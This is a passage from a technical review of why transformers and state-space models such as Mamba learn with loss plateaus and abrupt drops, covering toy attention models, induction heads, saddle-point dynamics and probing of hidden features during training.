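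Pantazopoulos and colleagues interpret this as the SSM layers compressing the context while attention retrieves the exact tokens. A difference between the two tasks fits this interpretation. In n-gram retrieval the model only has to copy an answer that is already in the sequence, whereas in position retrieval it must also translate what it finds into position tokens. But the tasks also differ in vocabulary size, sequence length and answer length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the translation step as the cause.

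The n-gram curves' shapes are weaker evidence than those of the position-retrieval curves. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues introduced the n-gram task in *Repeat After Me* (2024), where they also trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 tokens. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. Jelassi and colleagues attribute the sharp rises in their accuracy curves to a logarithmic training axis and a metric that gives credit only for a perfect copy. Accuracy per character rose more smoothly. Some of the steepness in the n-gram curves may have the same causes, whereas the transformer's transition on the position task also appears in the loss.

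Models that reached 95% accuracy also had not necessarily learned the same rule. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, the hybrids remained nearly perfect on strings of up to 400, while the transformer with rotary encoding got much worse. In another test, Pantazopoulos and colleagues placed the query pair at the start and inserted it at several places in the string, each time with a different continuation. Mamba2 chose the continuation from the last segment in more than 80% of cases. The transformer and the interleaved hybrid showed no such preference. All the models had reached perfect accuracy on the original task before these tests.

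### Limits of the experiment

Pantazopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic tasks may not capture everything that matters in real sequences, and they leave tests on full-scale language models and multimodal tasks to future work. They studied only decoder-only models, in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. They also expect the gates' behaviour to depend on how training starts and on its settings.

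Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, provide a partial test at a larger scale. They compared a transformer, Olmo 3, with Olmo Hybrid. Both language models have about 7 billion parameters, and their training data and methods were closely matched. The hybrid had a lower loss on most kinds of token. In prose, its advantage averaged 0.038 on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words such as prepositions. The advantage almost disappeared on tokens that completed a long repetition of earlier text, which a model can predict by copying.

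N-gram retrieval imitates this situation, and the small hybrids learned that task faster than the transformer. The two results are compatible, since a model that learns to copy sooner does not necessarily copy better in the end. Li and Merrill compared only the final checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter models, so their comparison does not show whether the hybrid or the transformer learned to copy first.

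## Why attention learns slowly and then quickly: a model that can be solved

The transformer in the position-retrieval experiment stayed at chance for about 7 million examples before its loss fell. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same plateau and drop in an attention model so small that two equations describe its whole training. The equations show how the model can improve throughout the plateau while its loss barely changes, and they predict how long the plateau lasts.

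### One relevant token among T

The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a vector of d random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The correct output is W\*x_T, where x_T is the last token and W\* is a fixed matrix. The model therefore has to learn which token matters and what to do with it. Its output is

`y = W Σ α_t x_t  (over all t ≤ T),  with α_t proportional to exp(a_t)`

The model has to learn the mapping W\* through the matrix W and which positions to attend to through the scores a_t. The scores are one learned number per position, so the model has no queries or keys. The loss is half the squared distance between y and the correct output, averaged over all possible inputs.

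Training starts with W and all the scores at zero, so every token receives the same attention, 1/T. The irrelevant tokens are interchangeable and their scores stay equal, while W grows only in the direction of W\*. Two numbers are then enough to describe the model. The learned weight w measures how far W has grown towards W\*, from 0 at the start to √d when the two are equal. The attention advantage Δa is the score of the relevant token minus the score of any other. It determines the attention α on the relevant token:

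`α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) e^(−Δa))`

In terms of these quantities, the loss is

`loss = ½ (1 − αw/√d)² + ½ (1 − α)² w² / (d(T − 1))`

The expression with αw/√d is the part of the correct output that is still missing. The rest is noise that irrelevant tokens add to the output.

The loss has a plateau because the missing part depends on the product of α and w. If w is zero, the output is zero and the loss is ½, however good the attention is. If the model learned the mapping W perfectly while attention was still uniform, the loss would be ½(1 − 1/T), which for 512 tokens is only 0.2% below its starting value, too small a change to see on a loss curve.

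### The feedback between weight and attention

Zucchet and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. One unit of time corresponds to one ordinary step at a learning rate of 1. The two numbers change according to

`dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)² w / (d(T − 1))`

`dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α) w² / (d(T − 1)) ]`

In the equation for w, the signal α(√d − αw)/d is the remaining error multiplied by the attention on the relevant token. At the start, α is 1/T, so w gets only 1/T of the signal it would get with perfect attention. The subtracted expression comes from the irrelevant tokens, whose noise increases with w and slows its growth.

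In the equation for Δa, the remaining error is multiplied by w. Attending to the right token doesn't help until W does something useful with it, so Δa is zero while w is zero. The noise from irrelevant tokens increases Δa here, because attending less to them reduces the noise. The factor α(1 − α) comes from the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights. It is small when α is close to 0 or 1, so changing the scores then has little effect on α.

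Attention and w therefore slow each other's growth while they are small and speed it up as they grow.

The delay depends heavily on this coupling, because each half of the problem is fairly quick to learn once the other half is in place. For T = 512 and d = 64, w closes 63% of the gap to its target in 64 units of time if all attention is on the relevant token. If attention stays at 1/512, the same progress takes 32,768 units. If W is perfect from the start, attention on the relevant token reaches 50% after about 530 units.

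When both start from nothing, a numerical solution of the two equations gives the following course:

| Time | w as a share of its target | Attention on the relevant token | Loss as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 6% | 0.2% | 99.97% |
| 4,096 | 15% | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| 5,120 | 26% | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| About 5,400 | 65% | 86% | 20% |

The first 1% of the improvement takes more than 5,000 units of time, and the next 79% takes fewer than 300. By time 4,096, the model has learned 15% of the mapping and doubled its attention to the relevant token, but the loss has fallen by only about a thousandth.

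After the transition, learning slows again. W overshoots its target, which compensates for attention that is still below 100%, then shrinks back as the last of the attention moves to the relevant token. This final phase is slow because of the factor 1 − α in the equation for Δa.

### How long the plateau lasts

Near the start, w and Δa are small and α is close to 1/T. Dropping all products of small quantities simplifies the equations to

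`dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa)  and  dΔa/dt = λw,  with λ = 1/(T√d)`

Their solution is

`w = sinh(λt)  and  Δa = cosh(λt) − 1`

At first w grows in proportion to time and Δa in proportion to its square, so the mapping gets a head start on attention. Later both grow exponentially at the rate λ. Inserting the solution into an approximation of the loss gives ½(1 − λ sinh(2λt)), and the time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is therefore about

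`t = ½ T√d · ln(2ε T√d)`

Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, the escape time is proportional to T√d. Doubling the sequence length doubles it, while doubling the dimension of the tokens increases it by about 41%.

Zucchet and colleagues checked this scaling in simulations. They counted the plateau as over when the loss had fallen to a fifth of its starting value, and also varied B, the number of copies of the relevant token in the sequence. The best fit was

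`plateau length = 1.51 T^0.99 B^(−0.99) d^0.49`

The fitted exponents are almost exactly the predicted 1, −1 and ½. For T = 512 and d = 64, the fitted law gives about 5,600 steps with one copy of the relevant token and about 1,400 with four copies.

The escape formula predicts the scaling much better than the duration. With ε = 0.8 it gives about 18,000 steps, three times too many. The simplified equations assume that attention rises in proportion to Δa, whereas the softmax makes it rise exponentially. As long as α is small, it is close to e^Δa/T, and a better approximation is

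`dw/dt = λe^Δa  and  dΔa/dt = λw e^Δa`

Dividing one equation by the other gives Δa = w²/2, and therefore

`λt = ∫ e^(−s²/2) ds  (from s = 0 to w)`

This integral never exceeds √(π/2), or about 1.25, however large w becomes, so in this approximation w would reach infinity at time 1.25 T√d, about 5,100 steps in the example. In the full model, w stops growing as the error approaches zero. The transition is still short because the growth rate keeps rising, whereas exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every interval.

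### Why repetition shortens the plateau

Repeating the relevant token B times in a sequence of T tokens makes the plateau B times shorter. Uniform attention then puts a total weight of B/T on the copies instead of 1/T on a single token, so both w and Δa receive a signal B times as strong.

Zucchet and colleagues also tried repetition across the training set. With probability p, they replaced the relevant token with one particular vector, the same each time. W then learns quickly what to do with that vector, which is enough to start moving attention to the right position. The better attention in turn speeds up learning for all other vectors. In theory, the plateau length is proportional to

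`T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)`

With d = 64, using the special vector half of the time cuts the plateau to about a quarter of its length, and using it a tenth of the time shortens it by about 17%. The plateau also ends earlier on test data that has no repetition. But the advantage is temporary, because the model sees the other vectors less often and eventually learns them more slowly than it would from varied data.

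### The same task in a real transformer

Zucchet and colleagues then trained an ordinary transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They moved the relevant token to a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra input feature, so the model had to find the token by its content. They used Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The loss still showed a plateau and a sharp drop, but the fitted law was different:

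`plateau length = 0.76 d^1.29 T^0.80 B^(−0.80)`

For T = 512 and d = 64, this gives about 24,000 steps with one copy and 7,900 with four. The table shows how much longer the plateau becomes when d or T doubles, including for a one-layer, one-head transformer trained with Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Model and optimiser | Effect of doubling d | Effect of doubling T |
|---|---|---|
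| Toy model, gradient flow | × 1.4 | × 2.0 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | × 2.4 | × 1.7 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | × 2.5 | × 1.5 |
| One-layer transformer, SGD | × 2.7 | × 2.1 |

With SGD, which is closer to gradient flow, the effect of sequence length is close to what the theory predicts. Adam weakens that effect and was up to almost a hundred times faster than SGD on the hardest versions of the task. The dimension matters far more in every transformer than the toy model predicts. When the relevant token was always in the same position, the exponent of T fell from 0.58 to 0.29, presumably because position is an easier cue than the marker. The theory explains the shape of the curve and the direction of each effect, but its exponents don't carry over to practical training.

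Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, give evidence from a different task that sequence length affects how abruptly transformers learn. Their transformers predicted the next state of a row of cells, where each cell's state depends on a small neighbourhood in the previous state. As the rows got longer, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt. Because the number of tokens per batch was constant, longer rows also meant fewer examples per batch, which may account for part of the change.

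Another of their tasks suggests that sparser attention is not always harder to learn. Each output bit was the parity of a fixed subset of the input bits, so it was 1 if the subset contained an odd number of ones. Transformers could learn very small and very large subsets, but with 32 input bits they failed on medium-sized ones, plausibly because there are far more possible subsets of medium size. The toy model does not have this difficulty.

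In the parity task, each of 16 output bits depended on three input bits, and the average loss fell in a series of steps. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the loss for each output bit separately and found that the steps corresponded to single bits, each learned abruptly. The order and timing varied with the random seed, whereas the two equations give a single time for each choice of T and d.

### Associative recall and the induction head

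In associative recall, a transformer needs two sparse attention patterns, one in each half of the induction head. Zucchet and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this task and measured the time until it reached 5% accuracy:

`plateau length = 0.55 (vocabulary size)^0.79 (number of pairs)^2.25`

Doubling the number of key-value pairs makes the plateau almost five times longer. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the plateau grows this quickly because two attention patterns have to develop together, and longer sequences slow each one. The learning curve had only one transition, and both patterns appeared during it.

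Repeating the queried pair within the sequence also shortened the plateau, by up to a factor of four, and using some queries more often across the training set shortened it by up to a factor of two. But too much repetition within the sequence taught the model a shortcut. If the queried key occurs several times, the model can answer with the most frequent value, which fails when every key occurs only once.

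Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar dependence on the number of pairs. They studied a simplified transformer with two attention layers and a linear output layer. For vectors of length D, it has 28D² parameters, or about 115,000 if D is 64. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of D, so 19 numbers are enough to describe the weights throughout training.

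In experiments by Muşat and colleagues, only three of these numbers became large. They set the strength of the first layer's attention, the second layer's attention and the output, and together they form an induction head. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly earlier.

With only these three numbers free to change, Muşat and colleagues proved that they always grow in the same order, starting from the output:

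1. The output weight grows first, in a time proportional to the number of pairs N. Untrained attention returns an average over the whole sequence, which contains the correct value with a weight of about 1/N. Passing this average on is slightly better than answering zero.
2. The second layer's attention follows, after a time proportional to N². It has to match the query with keys that the untrained first layer has mixed into the values only weakly. This adds another factor of 1/N to its learning signal.
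3. The first layer's attention grows last. By then the rest of the circuit works, so it receives a strong signal and catches up quickly.

The total time is proportional to N², close to the exponent of 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured. The fixed order is also compatible with their single transition, since the first layer follows soon after the second. However, the proof of the timing needs further assumptions, including that all input vectors are at right angles to each other and that the query always refers to the last pair. Olsson and colleagues observed induction heads in language models under much less controlled conditions.

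### From saddle to saddle

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) offers a more general explanation of plateaus. A saddle point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Near such a point the gradient is tiny, so training slows and the loss curve flattens. The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues starts near a saddle point, and its plateau lasts until training moves the parameters away from it.

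Larger networks have many saddle points because they contain smaller networks. Suppose a network with one attention head has reached the lowest loss it can achieve. A network with two heads computes the same function if one head matches that head and the other's weights are zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero at this point too, even though a second working head could reduce the loss. The same holds for neurons in fully connected networks and filters in convolutional ones, so they use the general term "units".

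They also proved that training cannot leave certain regions on its own. For example, two heads with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and keep acting as a single head. A path within such a region can lead from a saddle point where the network has one effective unit to another where it has two. If training stays close to these paths, the loss alternates between plateaus and drops, and the network gains one or a few effective units with each drop.

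Whether training stays close depends on some parts of the network growing much faster than others. Zhang and colleagues identify two causes:

- In linear networks, the cause is the data. Weights grow exponentially in every direction, but fastest in the direction in which input and output are most strongly correlated. If one direction grows twice as fast as another, it has grown a thousandfold by the time the other has grown 32-fold.
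- In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax, the cause is the initialisation, meaning the random weights at the start of training. Heads with larger weights grow disproportionately faster, roughly like a quantity v that follows dv/dt = v². If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the larger one reaches 1 at time 49, when the smaller one is still below 0.02.

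*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) reports such stages with ordinary softmax attention. In its task, the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. All three heads first attended to the most important group. One head then switched to the next group, and eventually each head attended to a different group. When all attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads received identical gradients and never separated, so the model learned only one group. When the three groups were equally important, the model learned one first and then the other two together.

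### When the same architecture learns smoothly

The plateaus depend on the initial weights as well as the architecture. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random initial weights shortened them in both linear networks and linear self-attention. Large random weights generally place a network far from the regions that lead from one saddle point to the next, so its loss falls smoothly, without distinct stages.

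The pattern of the initial weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights that already acted like a small number of units. If that number was too low for the task, the loss fell immediately and reached plateaus later. If it was exactly right, the loss fell rapidly with no plateau.

Changing the data can also remove stages. When all directions in the data were equally strong, the linear network learned them together, and only the initial plateau remained. In linear self-attention, the same change shortened the plateaus but did not remove them, as the theory predicts for stages that come from differences between heads.

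The effect of adding heads is less clear. With more heads, the largest initial weights tend to be closer together, so Zhang and colleagues expected shorter plateaus, and their simulations of linear self-attention showed them. Baherwani and colleagues also found that more heads made learning more efficient on their synthetic tasks. But in the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, four times as many heads made the plateau about 25% longer, although they did not adjust the learning rate to the size of the model.

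Transformers and SSMs usually start from different kinds of initial weights, so an experiment that compares their learning curves also compares two initialisation schemes. Zhang and colleagues analysed the course of training only for two-layer networks. They mention that others have seen stage-like curves in recurrent networks, which their theory does not cover.

### What the theories leave out

None of these theories models both an SSM and a transformer, so they can't explain on their own why the two learn differently. Other results suggest where the difference might come from.

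The softmax may be one reason attention learns abruptly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared softmax attention with linear attention on a copying task. As they increased the training data, softmax attention jumped to the copying pattern, while linear attention passed a threshold without a jump and then approached the pattern smoothly. An SSM layer also lacks a softmax and closely resembles linear attention with a decay, which may partly explain why it learns more gradually, but Lavie and colleagues did not test SSMs.

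The feedback between weight and attention is a weaker candidate because SSMs can have it too. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, analysed a simplified relative of Mamba that has to report the label attached to a token earlier in the sequence. Each token usually has the same label, so the model can get most answers right by memorising, but it has to read the sequence to catch the exceptions. Let r be the share of the token's signal that survives in the state until the query arrives. The weight that reads labels from the state grows in proportion to r, and r grows faster as this weight increases. If r is small at the start, the model memorises first and stays on a plateau for a time proportional to

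`1 / (r ln(1/r))`

Uniform attention gives every token the same initial signal, 1/T, whereas in an SSM the signal shrinks with distance. If the SSM's state keeps 95% of its content at each step, r is 0.6% for a token 100 steps back and 0.0035% for one 200 steps back. According to the formula, the plateau for the more distant token is about 84 times longer, while doubling T in the attention model only doubles the plateau. Tong and colleagues confirmed in experiments with Mamba that weaker decay at the start of training shortens or removes the plateau.

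*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong effect of distance. It studied a one-layer Mamba model that classifies sequences by whether two relevant tokens are close together. The number of training steps that guarantees success grows roughly exponentially with the distance between those tokens.

*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It analyses a one-layer Mamba model and a one-layer linear transformer on the same classification task, with labelled examples in the input. The guarantee for Mamba requires more training steps and larger batches, but Mamba tolerates a much higher share of corrupted examples. The analysis gives training times that are sufficient for success but doesn't describe the shape of the learning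 curve. The transformer also has no softmax, which is the part of attention that makes the transition in the toy model so short.

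## What transformers learn before their loss falls

Gopalani and Hu left the softmax out of their one-layer transformer because earlier work had attributed abrupt learning to it, but the loss still stayed flat and then fell steeply. Restoring the softmax lengthened the plateau. They mostly measured the plateau, during which the model's outputs, attention and hidden states (the vectors it computes for each token) change a good deal while the loss barely moves.

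### One easy answer out of sixteen

Their main task, the moving-window sum, is the one with the copied first answer. The 16 inputs x are random numbers between 1 and 16, and the 16 answers y are

`y_1 = x_1`

`y_i = (x_(i−1) + x_i) mod 17  (for i ≥ 2)`

For a shorter input, 5 14 9 3, the first answer is 5, copied from the input. The second is 5 + 14 = 19, which leaves 2 after subtracting 17. The third is 14 + 9 = 23, which leaves 6, and the fourth is 9 + 3 = 12. The full answer is 5 2 6 12.

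The model's early success on the first answer barely lowers the loss. Guessing gives a loss of ln 16 = 2.77 on the first answer and about ln 17 = 2.83 on each of the others, so learning the copy removes only 6% of the removable loss. Every training step used 256 newly generated sequences, so the later jump is not grokking, in which a model switches from memorising a fixed training set to using a general rule.

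Gopalani and Hu found partial solutions on other tasks too:

| Task | What the model outputs on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Running total of the inputs, modulo 17 | First answer correct |
| Addition of numbers with up to four digits | Leading digit of the sum (0 or 1) correct |
| Rearranging the inputs in a given order | The right tokens in the wrong order |
| Counting how often each input occurs | The same token throughout |

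In addition problems, the leading digit of the sum may be easy to learn because a crude rule is nearly enough to predict it. If all digits are random, then in 90% of cases the leading digits of the two numbers determine whether the sum has a fifth digit. Guessing in the remaining cases brings the accuracy to about 95%.

In the rearrangement task, per-token accuracy can hide what a model has learned. A model that outputs the 16 input tokens in random order gets about 12% of the answer tokens right, compared with 6% for pure guessing. Its per-token curves would show every position close to chance, even though it has already learned which tokens belong in the answer. To notice this, one has to look at the outputs themselves.

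### Attention changes before the loss does

To solve the moving-window sum, each answer has to draw on one or two particular inputs. The third answer in the example needs 14 and 9 and nothing else. Gopalani and Hu therefore defined an attention progress measure, the share of all attention that falls on the correct inputs:

`progress = Σ |A_ij| over the correct pairs / Σ |A_ij| over all pairs`

A_ij is the model's attention to token j when it computes the output at position i. The measure uses absolute values because attention scores can be negative without a softmax. If the scores for the third answer were 0.3 on the 14, 0.2 on the 9 and 0.5 on other tokens, the measure for that answer would be 0.5. If the model attended equally to every visible token, the measure would be about 0.08 over the 16 answers.

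Attention progress rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely decreased. The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues predicts this hidden growth, which here occurs in a transformer with a feedforward layer and learned embeddings. However, one can calculate attention progress only for a task whose correct attention pattern is known.

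### Repetition and near-parallel hidden states

Early in training, the model also tends to repeat the same token. For the input 5 14 9 3, a typical early answer would look like 5 8 8 8. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of answer tokens that equal the next one. This share was small at the start, rose to about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps, and fell again as attention improved. In correct answers it is only about 0.06.

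The hidden states become similar at the same time. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, rose to an average of about 0.95 across pairs of answer positions, excluding the first position. The similarity arises in the attention layer, since the vectors entering that layer were not nearly parallel and those leaving it were. The vectors leaving it also quickly grew longer. Apparently the untrained attention adds roughly the same large vector at every position, and the later layers then turn nearly identical vectors into identical tokens.

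The repetition does not come from the training data. In the running-total task, two neighbouring answers can never be equal, because no input is a multiple of 17. The model avoided immediate repeats, but it still built its early answers from only a few distinct tokens, and cosine similarity reached 0.8. Gradient descent seems to find repetitive output first. When Gopalani and Hu made the correct answer 16 copies of the first input, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

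A collapse of this kind is common, but it doesn't explain well how long a plateau lasts. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once and estimated the effective number of dimensions their hidden states occupied. This number fell sharply on every task within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, reaching about 2 for modular arithmetic. Yet the models learned easy tasks such as copying during the collapse, without a long plateau. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) reports a plateau without full collapse in other kinds of network. On a synthetic task, networks trained with ordinary backpropagation stayed near a constant prediction about as long as networks trained with an alternative method, although only the latter collapsed fully.

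### Changing attention during training

Attention improves before the loss falls, but this does not prove that poor attention keeps the loss high. Gopalani and Hu tested this in two ways. In one set of runs, they multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by a constant throughout training. In another, they froze parts of a fully trained model and retrained the rest from random weights.

| Intervention | Effect on the plateau |
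|---|---|
| Correct attention multiplied by 10 | Shorter |
| Correct attention multiplied by 0.5 or 0.2 | Much longer |
| Trained attention and embeddings from the start | Gone |
| Trained feedforward layer from the start | Still there |
| Trained embeddings and output layer from the start | Still there |

With the factor of 10, cosine similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. The boost also worked when it began at step 25, 50 or 75, and similarity then dropped immediately.

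The last two rows of the table show that only trained attention removed the plateau. The runs with trained attention also had trained embeddings, but trained embeddings alone did not help, so the attention weights must make the difference. Likewise, perfect attention saves the toy model more time than a perfect output mapping does.

Baherwani and colleagues repeated the test on their own tasks by adding a bonus to the correct attention scores before the softmax. Models then learned the parity task almost instantly, and their loss fell smoothly instead of in a series of steps. On rows of 512 cells, a model that otherwise made no progress learned the cell-updating task immediately.

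These interventions give the model information that it would normally have to discover, so they show where the bottleneck is but not why it occurs. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention learns slowly on such tasks and how its learning speed depends on task complexity. The plateau and its symptoms also appeared with more layers, more heads and plain stochastic gradient descent, so they are not specific to one configuration.

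### What carries over to language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same symptoms in early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of openly released language models. They had four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions. Before training, the average cosine similarity of the hidden states was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few training steps it exceeded 0.9 in all four models, and many answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to 0.43 at step 600.

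So repetition and near-parallel hidden states occur in real language models, but only at the very beginning of training runs that last many thousands of steps. The rest of the account is harder to apply to language models, because ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, which leaves the progress measure without a direct equivalent, and because Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on the training of these models. Their checkpoints therefore provide little evidence about skills that a language model acquires much later.

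Baherwani and colleagues come closer to that case. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, ten training runs per size, and looked for the first checkpoint at which a model completed a particular prompt correctly. One prompt required continuing a repeated sequence of digits, and another required working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. They then took the previous checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps earlier, and replaced its attention patterns with those from the later checkpoint, without changing any weights. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement.

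The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right attention patterns but did not yet produce them. The evidence covers only a short interval and a few prompts, and choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt used to test them makes a positive result more likely. Still, it extends the evidence for an attention bottleneck beyond models built for a single artificial task.

### Matrix completion: copying before computing

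In an earlier experiment, most of the model's output was already correct while its loss was on a plateau. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a BERT model, a transformer in which every token can attend to all others, to fill in missing entries of a matrix. This is possible only if the entries are related. In the simplest case, each row is a multiple of the others, so if one row is 2 4 and the next is 3 followed by a gap, the missing number is 6. They used 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2, in which every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows, and hid 30% of the entries at random.

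For about 15,000 steps the model copied the visible entries and predicted roughly 0 for each hidden one. Its mean squared error on hidden entries was 0.2236, close to the 2/9 (0.222) expected from always answering 0, so it had learned practically nothing about them. Then the error dropped, and by the end of training it was about 0.013.

Gopalani and colleagues confirmed the copying by filling every gap with a number such as 0.44, which the model then returned in those positions. The model also copied matrices of unrelated random numbers, for which no completion rule exists.

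The model can copy without attention because each output is at the same position as its input. Before the transition, the error on hidden entries stayed at 0.2236 when the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all tokens. After the transition, the same change raised that error from 0.013 to 0.218, near its plateau value, while the error on visible entries remained small.

The token embeddings, by contrast, had nearly reached their final arrangement before the loss dropped. They encode the size and sign of each number, which the model needs even for copying. Gopalani and colleagues also trained one component at a time, with all others fixed at their final values. The loss still plateaued when they trained attention, but not when they trained the feedforward layers or the token embeddings.

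Transplanting the final attention weights into the matrix model at step 4,000 did not help, which seems to conflict with the Pythia experiment. The error on hidden entries stayed at 0.2246. The likely reason is that the two models were too far apart in training for the rest of the younger network to use the new weights. The donor was 46,000 steps older, and its attention weights fitted positional embeddings that the younger model did not have. Those embeddings formed visible clusters only after the loss dropped. In Pythia, the two checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart.

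Which part of the task is easy also depends on the design. In a GPT-style version of the experiment, the model read the incomplete matrix and then wrote out the complete one, so it had to look up an earlier position even to copy a visible entry. Its loss dropped suddenly when it learned to copy, and it never filled in the missing entries as well as BERT did.

### Quiet features

Attention patterns are one kind of hidden progress. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for another kind, the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. They trained separate transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, finding shortest paths in a graph, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Across 18,544 training runs, they recorded the lowest loss reached with each amount of computation. On six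 tasks, this loss stayed flat or fell slowly as computation increased, then dropped steeply. Single runs showed similar drops.

The carry is the natural intermediate result in binary addition. To see whether a model represents it, Naidu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the carry from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They compared it with a probe on an untrained network of the same design. The probes began to beat this baseline while the loss was still on its plateau. Naidu and colleagues call intermediate results that appear during the plateau quiet features, and those that appear during or after the drop in loss loud features. In the largest-sum task, the quiet features included whether the previous number is negative, and the loud features included the largest sum ending at the current number.

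Addition also shows why a useful feature can leave the loss unchanged. Each bit of the sum is

`z = x + y + c  (mod 2)`

where x and y are the two input bits and c is the carry. If the model has any two of these three but not the last, z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss on it stays at ln 2. Naidu and colleagues suggest this all-or-nothing character as one reason for the quiet period.

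A probe can succeed even if the model has not computed the carry. The lower bits produce a carry when a weighted sum of them reaches a threshold, and a linear probe can calculate this. If attention has only gathered the right input bits in one hidden state, the probe can compute the carry from them. The untrained baseline shows that this does not work in just any network, so the model has learned something, but it may have learned only which bits to attend to.

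To find out whether the features matter, Naidu and colleagues removed them. They shifted each hidden state by the smallest amount that left the probe undecided:

`x* = x − ((w · x + b) / |w|²) w`

Here w and b are the probe's weights and offset. As a control, they removed random directions. The table gives the loss of accuracy beyond that of the control, in percentage points.

| Removed feature | 16-bit addition | 32-bit addition | 64-bit addition |
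|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 41.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 |
| Next bit of the first number | 0.0 | 92.7 | 6.4 |

Removing the carry caused a 20.3-point drop in multiplication, so the carry evidently matters. In breadth-first search, a way of visiting a graph level by level, removing the list of vertices still to visit caused a 43.6-point drop. The second row of the table is erratic, although every sum needs the bits of both numbers. A zero there probably means that the model can recover the bit from another layer or direction.

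These removals test whether a model that has largely solved the task uses the feature. Naidu and colleagues, for example, started from models whose loss was nearly zero. The results do not show that the early version of the feature caused the transition. Many probes got worse again after the loss dropped, which may mean that the models replaced their first representation with another.

Billa's probes predicted the correct output token itself. They succeeded at checkpoints where the model still failed, because a probe trained for one task can read a direction that the model's shared output layer does not yet use. Each probe had only 200 examples for training and testing combined, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. On easy tasks, the hidden states and the accuracy improved at nearly the same time, so Billa could not detect an advance signal.

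When transformers learn in stages, their internal representations don't always change before the loss falls. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers learned sequences generated from a hidden tree of variables. Linear probes recovered each variable at the learning stage that required it, so the internal representations changed as the loss fell.

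### Why no position came first in position retrieval

The transformer that Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained on position retrieval also learned a partial solution, which was that every answer is a position token. But this rule applies equally to all 200 positions, so it gives no position an advantage over the others.

The tasks differ in how many separate things a transformer has to learn. In the moving-window sum, the first answer follows a simpler rule than the other 15, and the transformer learns it early. In the parity task, each output bit needs its own attention pattern, and the transformer learns the bits one at a time. In position retrieval, finding the query's earlier occurrence is the same operation wherever that occurrence is, so a single attention pattern can serve all 200 positions. That would explain why they improve together. If so, the uniform jump comes from the combination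 of attention and task, and should not be expected from transformers in general.

The model may also be making progress while its accuracy stays flat at every position. This progress could be measured by the share of the query's attention that goes to its earlier occurrence, which is about 0.5% if the model attends equally to all 201 tokens. As in the toy model, this share could grow severalfold during the plateau without visibly changing the loss or any of the 200 accuracy curves.

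## Why state-space models learn the ends of a sequence first

In the position-retrieval experiment, Mamba2 learned the two ends of the sequence before the middle. The way an SSM's state fades explains fairly well why Mamba2 learned the last tokens early, but it can't explain why the first tokens, which are the furthest from the query, were also learned early.

### How a token fades from the state

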